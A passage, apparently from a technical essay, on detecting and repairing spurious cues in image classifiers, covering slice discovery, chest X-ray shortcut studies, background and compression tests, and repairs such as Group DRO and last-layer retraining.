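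Large faults take far fewer images to detect. Suppose a team photographs ten dumbbells on a bare floor and the classifier recognises two. If its true accuracy on such pictures were 98%, the chance of it recognising two or fewer would be about one in a trillion. So a team that already suspects the classifier relies on arms in the picture can check for a large fault in an afternoon. It needs hundreds of images only if the decision depends on whether accuracy is, say, 90% or 95%.

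Small groups also cause trouble when there are many of them, because the lowest measured accuracy tends to be below that group's true accuracy. With 100 groups of 20 images each and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the worst group will probably score 70% or less by chance. A team that finds a bad group this way should collect new images from that group and test the classifier on them before drawing conclusions.

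### Searching for weak groups without labels

Accuracy by group requires someone to name the cue. Slice discovery methods try to do without this by searching the test images for groups ("slices") that look alike and have a high error rate. The best-known method is the one that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. It has three steps:

1. Represent every test image as a list of numbers, using a model such as CLIP that represents text in the same way.
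2. Sort the images into groups whose members have similar lists, the same correct label and the same predicted label.
3. Average the lists in each group, subtract the average for the group's main class, and look up the phrase that best matches what remains.

The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. The program chooses the groups S to maximise

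Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

where zᵢ is the list for image i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. A larger γ gives groups that are more uniform in the type of error but less uniform in appearance. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so a buyer without access to the network can use it too.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases in which a model did badly on a known group. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first suggested phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness.

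One of those causes was a correlation between the class and something else in the image, which is how most training mishaps arise. For these cases, simply sorting the images by correct and predicted label did better than Domino's much more complex mixture model. Sorting puts all the false "dumbbell" predictions in one pile and all the missed dumbbells in another. This makes sense, since most of the dumbbells the invented classifier missed had no arm. A team should probably look through those piles before installing anything more elaborate.

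#### Later methods

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, adapted Domino to chest X-rays by adding the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each image. They trained classifiers for collapsed lung on data in which medical devices tended to appear in patients without the condition, then examined the ten most typical images of a discovered group. When the method used images alone, an average of 57% of these belonged to the group that the researchers had made difficult, compared with 64% when it also used the technical data. The gain was modest, since 47% of all misclassified images already belonged to that group. The words that distinguished the groups, such as "tube" and "line", did point to the devices.

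The method did much better when the weakness came from a shortage of side-view X-rays in training (62% to 91%, compared with 30% among all errors). It did worse when the cause was wrong labels, where only three of the seven versions beat that baseline. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because it returned up to five groups per run and Liu and colleagues scored the one that best matched the known answer. A team with an unknown fault couldn't tell which group that was.

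Konforti and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named attributes and then uses them to predict the class. Their method groups misclassified images by which attributes the model got wrong. On Waterbirds, 78% to 83% of the ten most typical images belonged to the true weak group, compared with 62% to 72% for Domino on the same models. The difference was much larger across whole groups (70% to 76%, against 17% to 24%). They think their method benefits from leaving out correctly classified images. But it only works if someone has already listed the relevant attribute and labelled it in the training data, which brings back part of the problem that slice discovery is meant to solve.

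#### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Someone still has to say what the pictures in a discovered group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a network to detect everyday objects, without implanting a fault. Fifteen computer science students then looked at sets of 20 images chosen by Domino, by another method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the network's errors. For each set, they wrote down the kind of image they thought the network did badly on, such as broccoli on a pizza.

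The researchers checked these guesses on other images that fitted the description, and counted a guess as correct if accuracy there was more than 20 points below the average for the object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 guesses:

| Source of the images | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. That is still a good result for Domino, especially since the faults were natural.

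The students also marked how many of the 20 images in each group fitted their own description. The average was about 13 for both methods and 9 for random errors, so the methods' groups made more sense to people. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 images were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

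Johnson and colleagues argue convincingly that this happens because the methods look for errors, so they may pick out the failures within a larger group that the network handles well. Twenty misclassified photographs of trains in snow look like proof that snow is the problem, even if the network recognises hundreds of other trains in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and proposes a separate tool that tries to find every image matching a description, so that a team can test the hypothesis on the whole group.

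Like Barlow, slice discovery starts from the classifier's errors, so it can also miss a cue that appears in every image of a class. Achara and colleagues point out that even a correctly identified group shows only which images are at risk, not what the classifier responds to in them.

### Testing at another hospital

Chest X-rays are the best-studied case of testing on images from another source, and researchers have applied inspection to some of the same classifiers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept Indiana for testing. The results, as AUC, were:

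| Training data | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks excellent on its own held-out test. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital would give an AUC of 0.861 on the same test. A second network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases at both sites. The pneumonia classifier could therefore have used the same information to improve its test score.

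The researchers didn't need outside data to see that something was wrong. When they scored the combined network on each hospital's patients separately, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Identifying the hospital doesn't help the network rank patients within the same hospital, so scoring each hospital separately removes that advantage. Most teams know where their images came from, so this is about the easiest useful test they could run.

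Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by drawing equal numbers of patients from both hospitals and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the held-out test. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital, the network's score rose on the held-out test but not in Indiana.

The Indiana results also show the sample-size problem. For the two networks each trained on data from a single hospital, the held-out and Indiana scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. But the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's Indiana score ran from 0.644 to 0.807. That range is compatible with either a serious drop or an improvement.

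Heatmaps would have been less useful here. Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for the network that recognised the hospital and found that many parts of the image contributed to its answer. Particularly influential details, such as the letter marking the patient's left or right side, stood out only after they subtracted the average.

#### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays in the training data came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

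The networks did very well on held-out images, but on X-rays from a region of Spain they lost half of their predictive performance, presumably measured from the AUC of 0.5 that guessing would give. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks lost as much, and so did networks that predicted only COVID-19 instead of several conditions. The loss also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so a difference in what the labels meant did not explain it either.

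The outside test could not show what the networks relied on, so the researchers made heatmaps using a version of integrated gradients that replaces the blank baseline with many real X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

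The researchers also trained image generators, each for about a week, to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. The generators changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image. These pictures show how the two sets of X-rays differ, but the classifiers may not use those differences. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through the classifiers, which reliably switched to the other diagnosis. This means the generators had changed most of what mattered to the classifiers, but it doesn't show which changes mattered.

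Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual X-rays. They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative image and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its log odds by 6.57. All three changes were larger than chance would explain, but they come from a handful of images, so they show that these cues can strongly affect a prediction but not how often they do.

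#### What better-matched data changed

To test whether the odd mixture of sources explained all this, DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks on Spanish data only, with negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia and positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images and badly on outside ones, so taking both classes from one region evidently wasn't enough. The outside test was harsh, because it used the collection of publication images and NIH X-rays, which had many misleading cues. But the Spanish data also had its own differences between positive and negative images, since they came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

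The study also found that some cues work at more than one hospital, which weakens outside testing. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals too, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both collections. If such a cue is associated with the diagnosis in both places, a classifier that relies on it will pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This inference is reasonable but rough, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared and not how much of the other half came from shared cues.

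The outside test measured how much the classifier's performance depended on the source of the data. Inspecting the heatmaps and generated images suggested reasons for this, including some that the test could have missed, but a hospital could not have used them to work out how much worse the classifier would do there.

#### Later medical cases

Some later studies look for the problem in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to only one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients from others better than chance, the property could serve as a spurious cue. Both sharpness and contrast separated the patients in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical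 professionals. The method can find only cues for which someone has built a detector, so those three datasets could still contain others.

Performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set its training data came from and 0.67 on the other, which covered a longer, partly overlapping period. Cameras, treatments and patients change over time, so a team without a partner hospital can at least hold back its most recent images for testing.

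In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found no clinically viable models. The paper offers software that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review. Liu and colleagues' 2026 work used simulated faults, so it provides little evidence of how common such problems are in classifiers that hospitals now use.

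### Images built to break a cue

Instead of hoping that another source breaks the link between cue and class, a team can break it deliberately. ImageNet-9 does this for backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and wheeled vehicles, cuts out the objects and pastes them onto new backgrounds. In one version the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in a second version from a photograph of a random class. The measure of interest is the background gap:

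background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The images with same-class backgrounds and those with random backgrounds both contain pasted objects, so comparing them cancels out most of the effect of pasting. If a classifier gets 90% right with same-class backgrounds and 78% with random ones (invented figures), the 12-point gap is a fair estimate of how much it depends on the background. Waterbirds is built the same way, but with only two kinds of background.

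This design works because almost every photograph has a background to replace. It's harder to apply when the cue is an arm gripping a dumbbell, and a classifier with a small background gap may still rely on objects that were cut out along with the main one. To test for such cues, a team can search for real photographs that show the cue without the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did for Spurious ImageNet.

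Other public test sets change many things at once. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Stojnić and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training classified 44.2%, 34.5% and 26.4% of these images correctly, respectively. Networks of this design usually classify about three quarters of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The drop on drawings shows that the network depends on something they lack, but this could be colour, texture, background or all three, so the result helps little in deciding what to fix.

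#### Generated test images

An image generator could ease the sample-size problem by producing as many pictures of dumbbells without arms as a team wants, but someone has to check them because the generator may add the arm anyway. The pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that nobody can see. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks entirely on pictures from Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the traces that processing leaves in photographs, along with their link to particular classes.

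A classifier may therefore do badly on generated dumbbells for reasons unrelated to arms. As with pasted objects, the team should also generate dumbbells *with* arms, using the same generator and settings, and compare the two scores. If both are low, the problem is with generated pictures, and the test provides very little evidence about arms.

### Measuring cues that people can't see

A test can measure the effect of processing and camera traces quite precisely, although looking at pictures will not help detect them. Stojnić and colleagues used two measures. For the first, they froze a trained network and fitted a simple classifier to predict, for example, the compression setting from the network's features. As in the OSCAR experiments, success shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the network's answer.

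The second measure deals with that. The program labels each test photograph according to the most similar labelled photographs, where similarity depends on the network's features. It does this twice:

1. Photographs of the correct class have the same processing as the test photograph, and all others have different processing.
2. Photographs of the wrong classes have the same processing as the test photograph, and those of the correct class have different processing.

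The measure is the difference in accuracy:

Δ = | A₁ − A₂ |

If processing doesn't affect the network's predictions, the two accuracies are equal and Δ is zero. If the network treats photographs as similar because they went through the same compression, its accuracy rises in the first arrangement and falls in the second. Nobody can retake an old photograph with another camera, so to test for camera traces the researchers used an existing collection of the same subjects photographed with different types of camera, such as smartphones and digital cameras.

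The researchers applied the measures to networks trained on ImageNet and on the larger ImageNet-21k. The link between class and compression is weak in both datasets, at 0.047 for ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). Even so, the networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to processing across four network designs. Small differences in training may explain part of this, but networks were also more sensitive in the controlled experiments, where the researchers strengthened the link themselves.

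This result complicates a team's choice of network, because Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet-21k relied *less* on visible cues such as bird feeders. The same training data can apparently help with one kind of cue and hurt with another, and a team that tests only for visible cues would miss the harm.

The controlled experiments also suggest that testing for one trace can partly replace testing for others. When Stojnić and colleagues strengthened the link between class and compression, the network's features also contained more information about resizing, camera make and aperture. Compression is by far the easiest of these to vary. A team can re-save its test images at several quality settings and count how many predictions change, which takes minutes and needs no new labels. If few change, that would be mildly reassuring about other traces too.

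Training methods that reduced the networks' sensitivity to traces also tended to raise accuracy on shifted tests. For the ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains may not come entirely from relying less on traces. The training used blurred, recoloured and grey versions of the photographs, and training on grey pictures would probably help a network with drawings anyway.

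### When no test image contains the cue

All these tests depend on the images that a team has or thinks of making. Usually the missing images are those in which the cue and the class appear separately. But the cue itself can be missing, particularly when a team tests a network that someone else trained. A hospital might buy an X-ray classifier that relies on another hospital's tag and test it thoroughly on its own X-rays, none of which have the tag. The fault would appear only when a patient arrived with a tagged X-ray from the other hospital.

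Casper and colleagues' implanted faults show how hard such faults can be to find by testing. Four of the twelve depend on a combination of class and cue. For example, when a picture of a strawberry is added to photographs of red wolves, the network labels 92% of them "goose". To keep the effect specific to wolves, the researchers also added strawberries to training photographs of other classes and left the labels unchanged. A tester who pasted strawberries into a few hundred random photographs would therefore probably find nothing. Trying 200 possible cues on each of 1,000 classes would mean testing 200,000 combinations, and strawberries might not be among the 200 cues.

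Casper and colleagues point out that many inspection methods, like held-out testing, miss cues that are absent from the available images. A heatmap needs an image that contains the cue, and so does any method that shows people the photographs with the strongest activation. They add that if a team has such images, checking how the network classifies them may work as well as a heatmap or better. On this argument, the distinctive value of inspection lies in methods that construct their own inputs, such as feature visualisation and the patch generators, because these can in principle produce a cue, such as a strawberry, that appears in nobody's data.

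In practice they often fail to, as the participants' answers in that study showed. A method that relies on an image generator can also produce only what the generator has learned to produce. But when a generated image does suggest a cue, the team no longer has to guess which pictures to collect, and can calculate the cue's spurious score on photographs of each class.

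## Repairing the training data

A high spurious score shows that arms trigger the label "dumbbell", but not which training photographs caused this or what to do about them. When the cue is as visible as an arm, someone can see the problem by looking through the dumbbell photographs. The problem is harder to see when the classifier misclassifies a photograph because the cue is missing from it.

### Tracing a cue to its training images

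Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, set up a failure of this kind. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not cows, and left the test photographs unchanged. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often labelled ordinary sheep "cow". A Grad-CAM heatmap of one mislabelled test photograph mainly highlighted the sheep. An inspector might have concluded that the network was using the right part of the picture and had confused two similar animals. No heatmap of that photograph could have marked the square, because the photograph didn't contain one.

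Bacha and George therefore make heatmaps of the training images. Their method first scores how much each training image matters to the test image:

S = cos( ∇ℓ(test), ∇ℓ(train) )

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on an image with respect to the network's weights. S is close to 1 if changing the weights to reduce the loss on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image, and negative if it would increase it. The program then picks the training images with the most extreme scores and computes the gradient of S with respect to their pixels. This gives a map that makes it easier to see what the influential images have in common. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the map marked the square.

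To check that the maps mark pixels that matter, Bacha and George kept only the 20% of pixels in a training image that the map ranked highest, blanked out the rest and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. In another experiment, they varied the share of dog photographs with a coloured square. The more the network relied on the square, the more the maps concentrated on it. But the test images were ships with the same square added, so an ordinary heatmap could have marked it too. The sheep example is the evidence for cues that are missing from the test image, where the method would be most useful.

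To use this method, a team also needs the training images and at least one error that reveals the problem. If someone is holding the dumbbell in every test photograph, the team will have no such error to trace.

### Adding counterexample images

The obvious repair is to collect photographs in which the cue and the class come apart. There are two kinds, dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells, and they do different things. The table shows an invented training set before and after a team adds 900 photographs of one or both kinds:

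| | Original | Armless dumbbells added | Both kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell, arm | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Dumbbell, no arm | 50 | 950 | 950 |
| Other object, arm | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Other object, no arm | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Share of photographs with an arm that show a dumbbell | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Share of photographs without an arm that show a dumbbell | 5% | 50% | 50% |

If the team adds only photographs of dumbbells without arms, a missing arm is no longer evidence against a dumbbell, but 95% of the photographs with an arm still show a dumbbell. The learning rule from the first section also implies that these additions aren't enough, because armless dumbbells barely activate a forearm unit and so barely change its weight. They mostly strengthen the weight on the bar. To lower the arm's weight, the team has to add photographs of arms with other labels. "Arm" is probably not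 one of the classifier's classes, so these photographs have to show something that is, such as a hand holding a hammer.

Even a few counterexamples in the training data can improve accuracy considerably. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) trained ordinary networks on two versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 46.4% when every training bird was on its usual background and 64.9% when 5% were not. The second classifier still got about a third of its worst group wrong, which makes it unfit for most uses.

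New photographs can also introduce new cues. If all 900 armless dumbbells come from a shop's catalogue, a plain white background predicts "dumbbell". The new photographs may also be too uniform. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, and most of the existing repairs it tested lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy. A network repaired with dumbbells on racks may similarly do worse on dumbbells in boxes.

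#### Generating the counterexamples

When real counterexamples are scarce, a team can make them by editing images. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method from Bender and colleagues, uses the same edited images to find a cue and to repair the network. A person picks out the false counterfactuals, in which the classifier's prediction has changed but the object hasn't, and the team adds them to the training data with their original labels. For example, an image of a face in which only the copyright tag has changed keeps the label "not smiling".

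Delzer and Bender point out that, unlike most of the methods below, this works even if the training data contain no counterexamples. It requires an image generator trained for the task and a lot of human judgement. Their experiments used four edited images for each of about 1,000 photographs, with a second classifier, trained on balanced data, replacing the human judge. That substitute wouldn't be useful in practice, because a team with such a classifier would release it instead of repairing the first one.

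Edited images can also teach the network to recognise the editing. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* describes a classifier that relies on the presence of people to detect tennis rackets. If a team painted people out of only the racket photographs, the painted area would itself predict a racket. The method therefore edits images so that the label no longer depends on whether a person is present, while keeping any link between the label and the traces of editing as weak as possible.

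### Removing the cue, or adding it everywhere

A team can also keep the same photographs and remove the cue from them. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) does this for a watermark. It splits images into visual components, ranks these by how much they overlap with an outline of the watermark, and deletes roughly the top 5%. The paper argues that cleaning the data is better than correcting a network, because the cleaned data also protect any network trained on them later. This is a real advantage, but the protection covers only this watermark, which someone first had to find and outline.

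Cropping and painting out work best for a cue that is separate from the object, unlike an arm gripping the bar. A gentler option is to add noise to everything except the object. When *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tried this, the networks overfitted to the noise and did worse on clean photographs. Leaving the noise out of a random share of batches, such as half, gave a better compromise.

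Removing the cue only when the classifier is in use is a poor substitute for retraining. When Wang and Lu tried this on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%. But accuracy on birds in front of their usual background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%, probably because the network had never learned to classify birds without a background cue.

The opposite approach is to put the cue on photographs of every class, so that it no longer predicts any particular class. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes a natural case for this approach. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and heatmaps of a ResNet-50 highlighted it. Overlaying a similar watermark on all the validation photographs lowered the network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

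They then retrained a network's final layer on photographs with randomly added watermarks. The overall drop shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, and the rise for cartons shrank from 30 points to 14. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. This repair is easy when a program can draw the cue, but arms are much harder to add convincingly.

Background augmentation applies the same logic by placing objects on varied backgrounds during training. In the same experiments, it reduced the background gap on ImageNet-9 only from 5.2 points to 4.7. The researchers retrained only the final layer, and retraining the whole network might well have reduced the gap further.

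### Balancing and reweighting the groups

If the data already contain some counterexamples, a team can make them count for more. The simplest way is to discard photographs until every combination of class and cue is equally common. Another is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g)

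In practice the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. This requires a label for the cue on every training and validation image.

Reweighting also fails when a large network memorises the few images of dumbbells without an arm. The loss on those images is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight changes almost nothing. Delzer and Bender describe strong regularisation and early stopping as the usual remedies, since both make memorising harder.

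Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids labelling the training images for the cue. It trains one network briefly, assumes that the photographs this network gets wrong are mostly the ones without the cue, and gives those more weight when training a second network. That assumption fits the armless dumbbells in the invented example. However, JTT also gives extra weight to mislabelled photographs, because a network tends to get those wrong too.

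### Retraining only the last layer

Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer, so a team can try to correct those weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The team trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits the last layer on a small dataset in which the cue isn't correlated with the class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) showed that this can match methods that need much more computation. For networks trained on ImageNet, refitting the last layer took minutes on a single graphics processor.

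The method assumes that the network has learned both the object and the cue but gives the cue too much weight. That may be true of the hummingbird and its feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues think their classifiers never learned the ice-hockey puck, in which case there would be no puck feature to give more weight to. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, describe a case in between, where a network learns a useful attribute but discards it before the last layer. They refitted a classifier on features selected from all the layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard tests.

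Retraining a classifier's last layer seems to help mainly because the new data are better balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no improvement when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Some versions of the method appear to succeed without group labels, but the paper attributes their gains mainly to data selection or weighting that happens to balance the groups.

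Delzer and Bender found that retraining on a balanced set can also fail. They had only eight training images in each rare group, so the balanced set contained 32. In most cases the network had already memorised all 32 during its original training, which left almost no loss to learn from. Using images left out of the original training would avoid this, so a team should set some aside before training starts.

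### How much the repairs help

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after three repairs. The Waterbirds figures, from Wang and Lu, are averages over two types of network. The others come from Delzer and Bender, who gave Group DRO and last-layer retraining the true group labels.

| Data | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last layer only | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.8% | 91.0% | 89.8% | – |
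| CelebA, hair colour | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| Tissue slides, two hospitals | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

The two standard repairs did almost nothing on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a cue for hair colour, although they usually do very well on that dataset. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 88.3% for Group DRO, 81.1% for JTT and 92.0% for a newer method with group labels. The uncorrected network of O'Mahony and colleagues got 47.8%.

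Most of the difference probably comes from the data. Delzer and Bender used 800 training images and made gender match hair colour in 98% of them, whereas earlier tests had hundreds of images in the rare groups. They also started from random weights, while many published results start from a network trained on ImageNet. Medical teams' situation is often closer to Delzer and Bender's than to the standard one.

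The follicles are the most realistic case because the researchers used the data as they found them. The task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around them. But growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the network relied on size. All the repairs helped, but I'd ignore their ranking because the test set is so small. The two rarer groups have 272 images between them, and only about a tenth of those were test images, so one image can shift a group's accuracy by several points.

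CFKD did best overall in this study, but Bender helped to devise it. And on a second version of the tissue slides, where the cue was distributed differently, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

Choosing the settings for a repair can be as hard as the repair itself. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each rare group of most datasets, so a bad setting could look excellent if the network classified both correctly. Published figures also depend heavily on the setup. The two uncorrected networks quoted here for the standard version of Waterbirds differ by 11 points (64.9% and 75.8%), almost as much as the repairs gain. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports large gaps between its results and published ones, though it used a simpler training setup and different test data. A team should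 measure its own network before and after a repair rather than expect the gain a paper reports.

### When fixing one cue strengthens another

Real photographs have many cues, but Waterbirds has only one planted cue, so Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training pictures, and so does the object. Both match in 90.25% of them and neither in 0.25%.

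The researchers then applied Group DRO with labels for one cue, the other or both. The last three columns show how many points accuracy falls, relative to the usual mix of pictures, when a cue doesn't match the car:

| Cues labelled | Accuracy, usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
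| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Repairing the data for one cue roughly doubled the harm from the other. This is expected, because balancing the data by object leaves the background as good a predictor as before, and a network that can no longer use the fire hydrant is more likely to use the street. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that networks depend more on strong cues than on weak ones, so a cue that looked minor in the first inspection could become the main one after a repair.

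The result is less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The original network failed worst when both cues were wrong, and even the one-sided repairs helped there by 13 to 14 points. Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often each combination of cues will occur after release.

The largest increase came from discarding images to balance the objects, which raised the accuracy lost on wrong backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2. A shortage of data may explain part of this increase. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). Balancing by object leaves 200 in each of four groups, or 800 in all. Balancing by both cues leaves ten in each of eight groups, and the network trained on those 80 images was only 71.1% accurate on the usual mix.

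Methods that guess the cue had the same problem. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, the two figures were about equal. JTT uses a half-trained network like this to pick out difficult photographs. With one pass, it reduced the harm from wrong backgrounds but increased the harm from wrong objects, and with two passes it did the reverse.

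On ImageNet too, varying the backgrounds or the textures raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. Li and colleagues got better results by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus a small classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for a new picture. On UrbanCars this kept all three losses below 6 points. But they had to specify the kinds of cue in advance, and an unlisted cue could still grow stronger. After any repair, a team therefore has to check that the old cue has gone and inspect the network again for new ones.

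### What a diagnosis adds

Most of these repairs require someone to identify the cue first. Collecting pictures of dumbbells without arms, painting out the arms, or balancing the data by whether an arm is present is possible only once someone has thought of arms. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts repairs by the labels they require. By that measure, JTT still depends on cue labels, because it uses them in validation to choose its settings, though not in training.

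In CFKD, a person only judges whether the object has changed, so the method can start without a named cue. Methods that use no cue information have to rely on an assumption instead, such as that networks learn cues earlier than objects. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no method can remove a cue without an assumption of this kind.

Collecting training photographs from the place where the classifier will work repairs the data without a diagnosis or a clever assumption. If an online shop can label 20,000 of its own product photographs, most of the dumbbells will be on racks, and arms will stop predicting the label. So will other misleading cues that the shop's photographs don't share, including ones that nobody has noticed. I think visualisation then adds little to the repair, and the time is better spent on labelling. It could still reveal a misleading cue in the shop's photographs,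 such as a logo that appears on one brand.

Visualisation is more useful when photographs are expensive, because it can help decide which ones to collect. Data can only be balanced with respect to particular features, so a hospital that can afford 300 more X-rays has to know whether to look for untreated patients, other scanners or other views. Visualisation can also suggest which repair might work. If the generated images for "puck" and the photographs that activate it most strongly show only players and the rink, retraining the last layer probably won't help much, and the team needs photographs in which the puck is visible.

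Visualisation is much less good at supplying the group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated their experiments with groups found by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. For hair colour they got no usable groups, because the heatmaps tended to cluster by background colour rather than gender. For smiling faces with a watermark, only 20% of the images in one supposed rare group belonged there. Delzer and Bender knew the cue and still needed a lot of manual adjustment. Once an inspection has suggested a cue, someone should label the images for it by looking at the photographs.

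### Penalising the heatmap

Some repairs leave the photographs alone and change what the network is trained to do with them. If annotators have outlined the object, the loss can include a penalty for using anything else. In a simple form:

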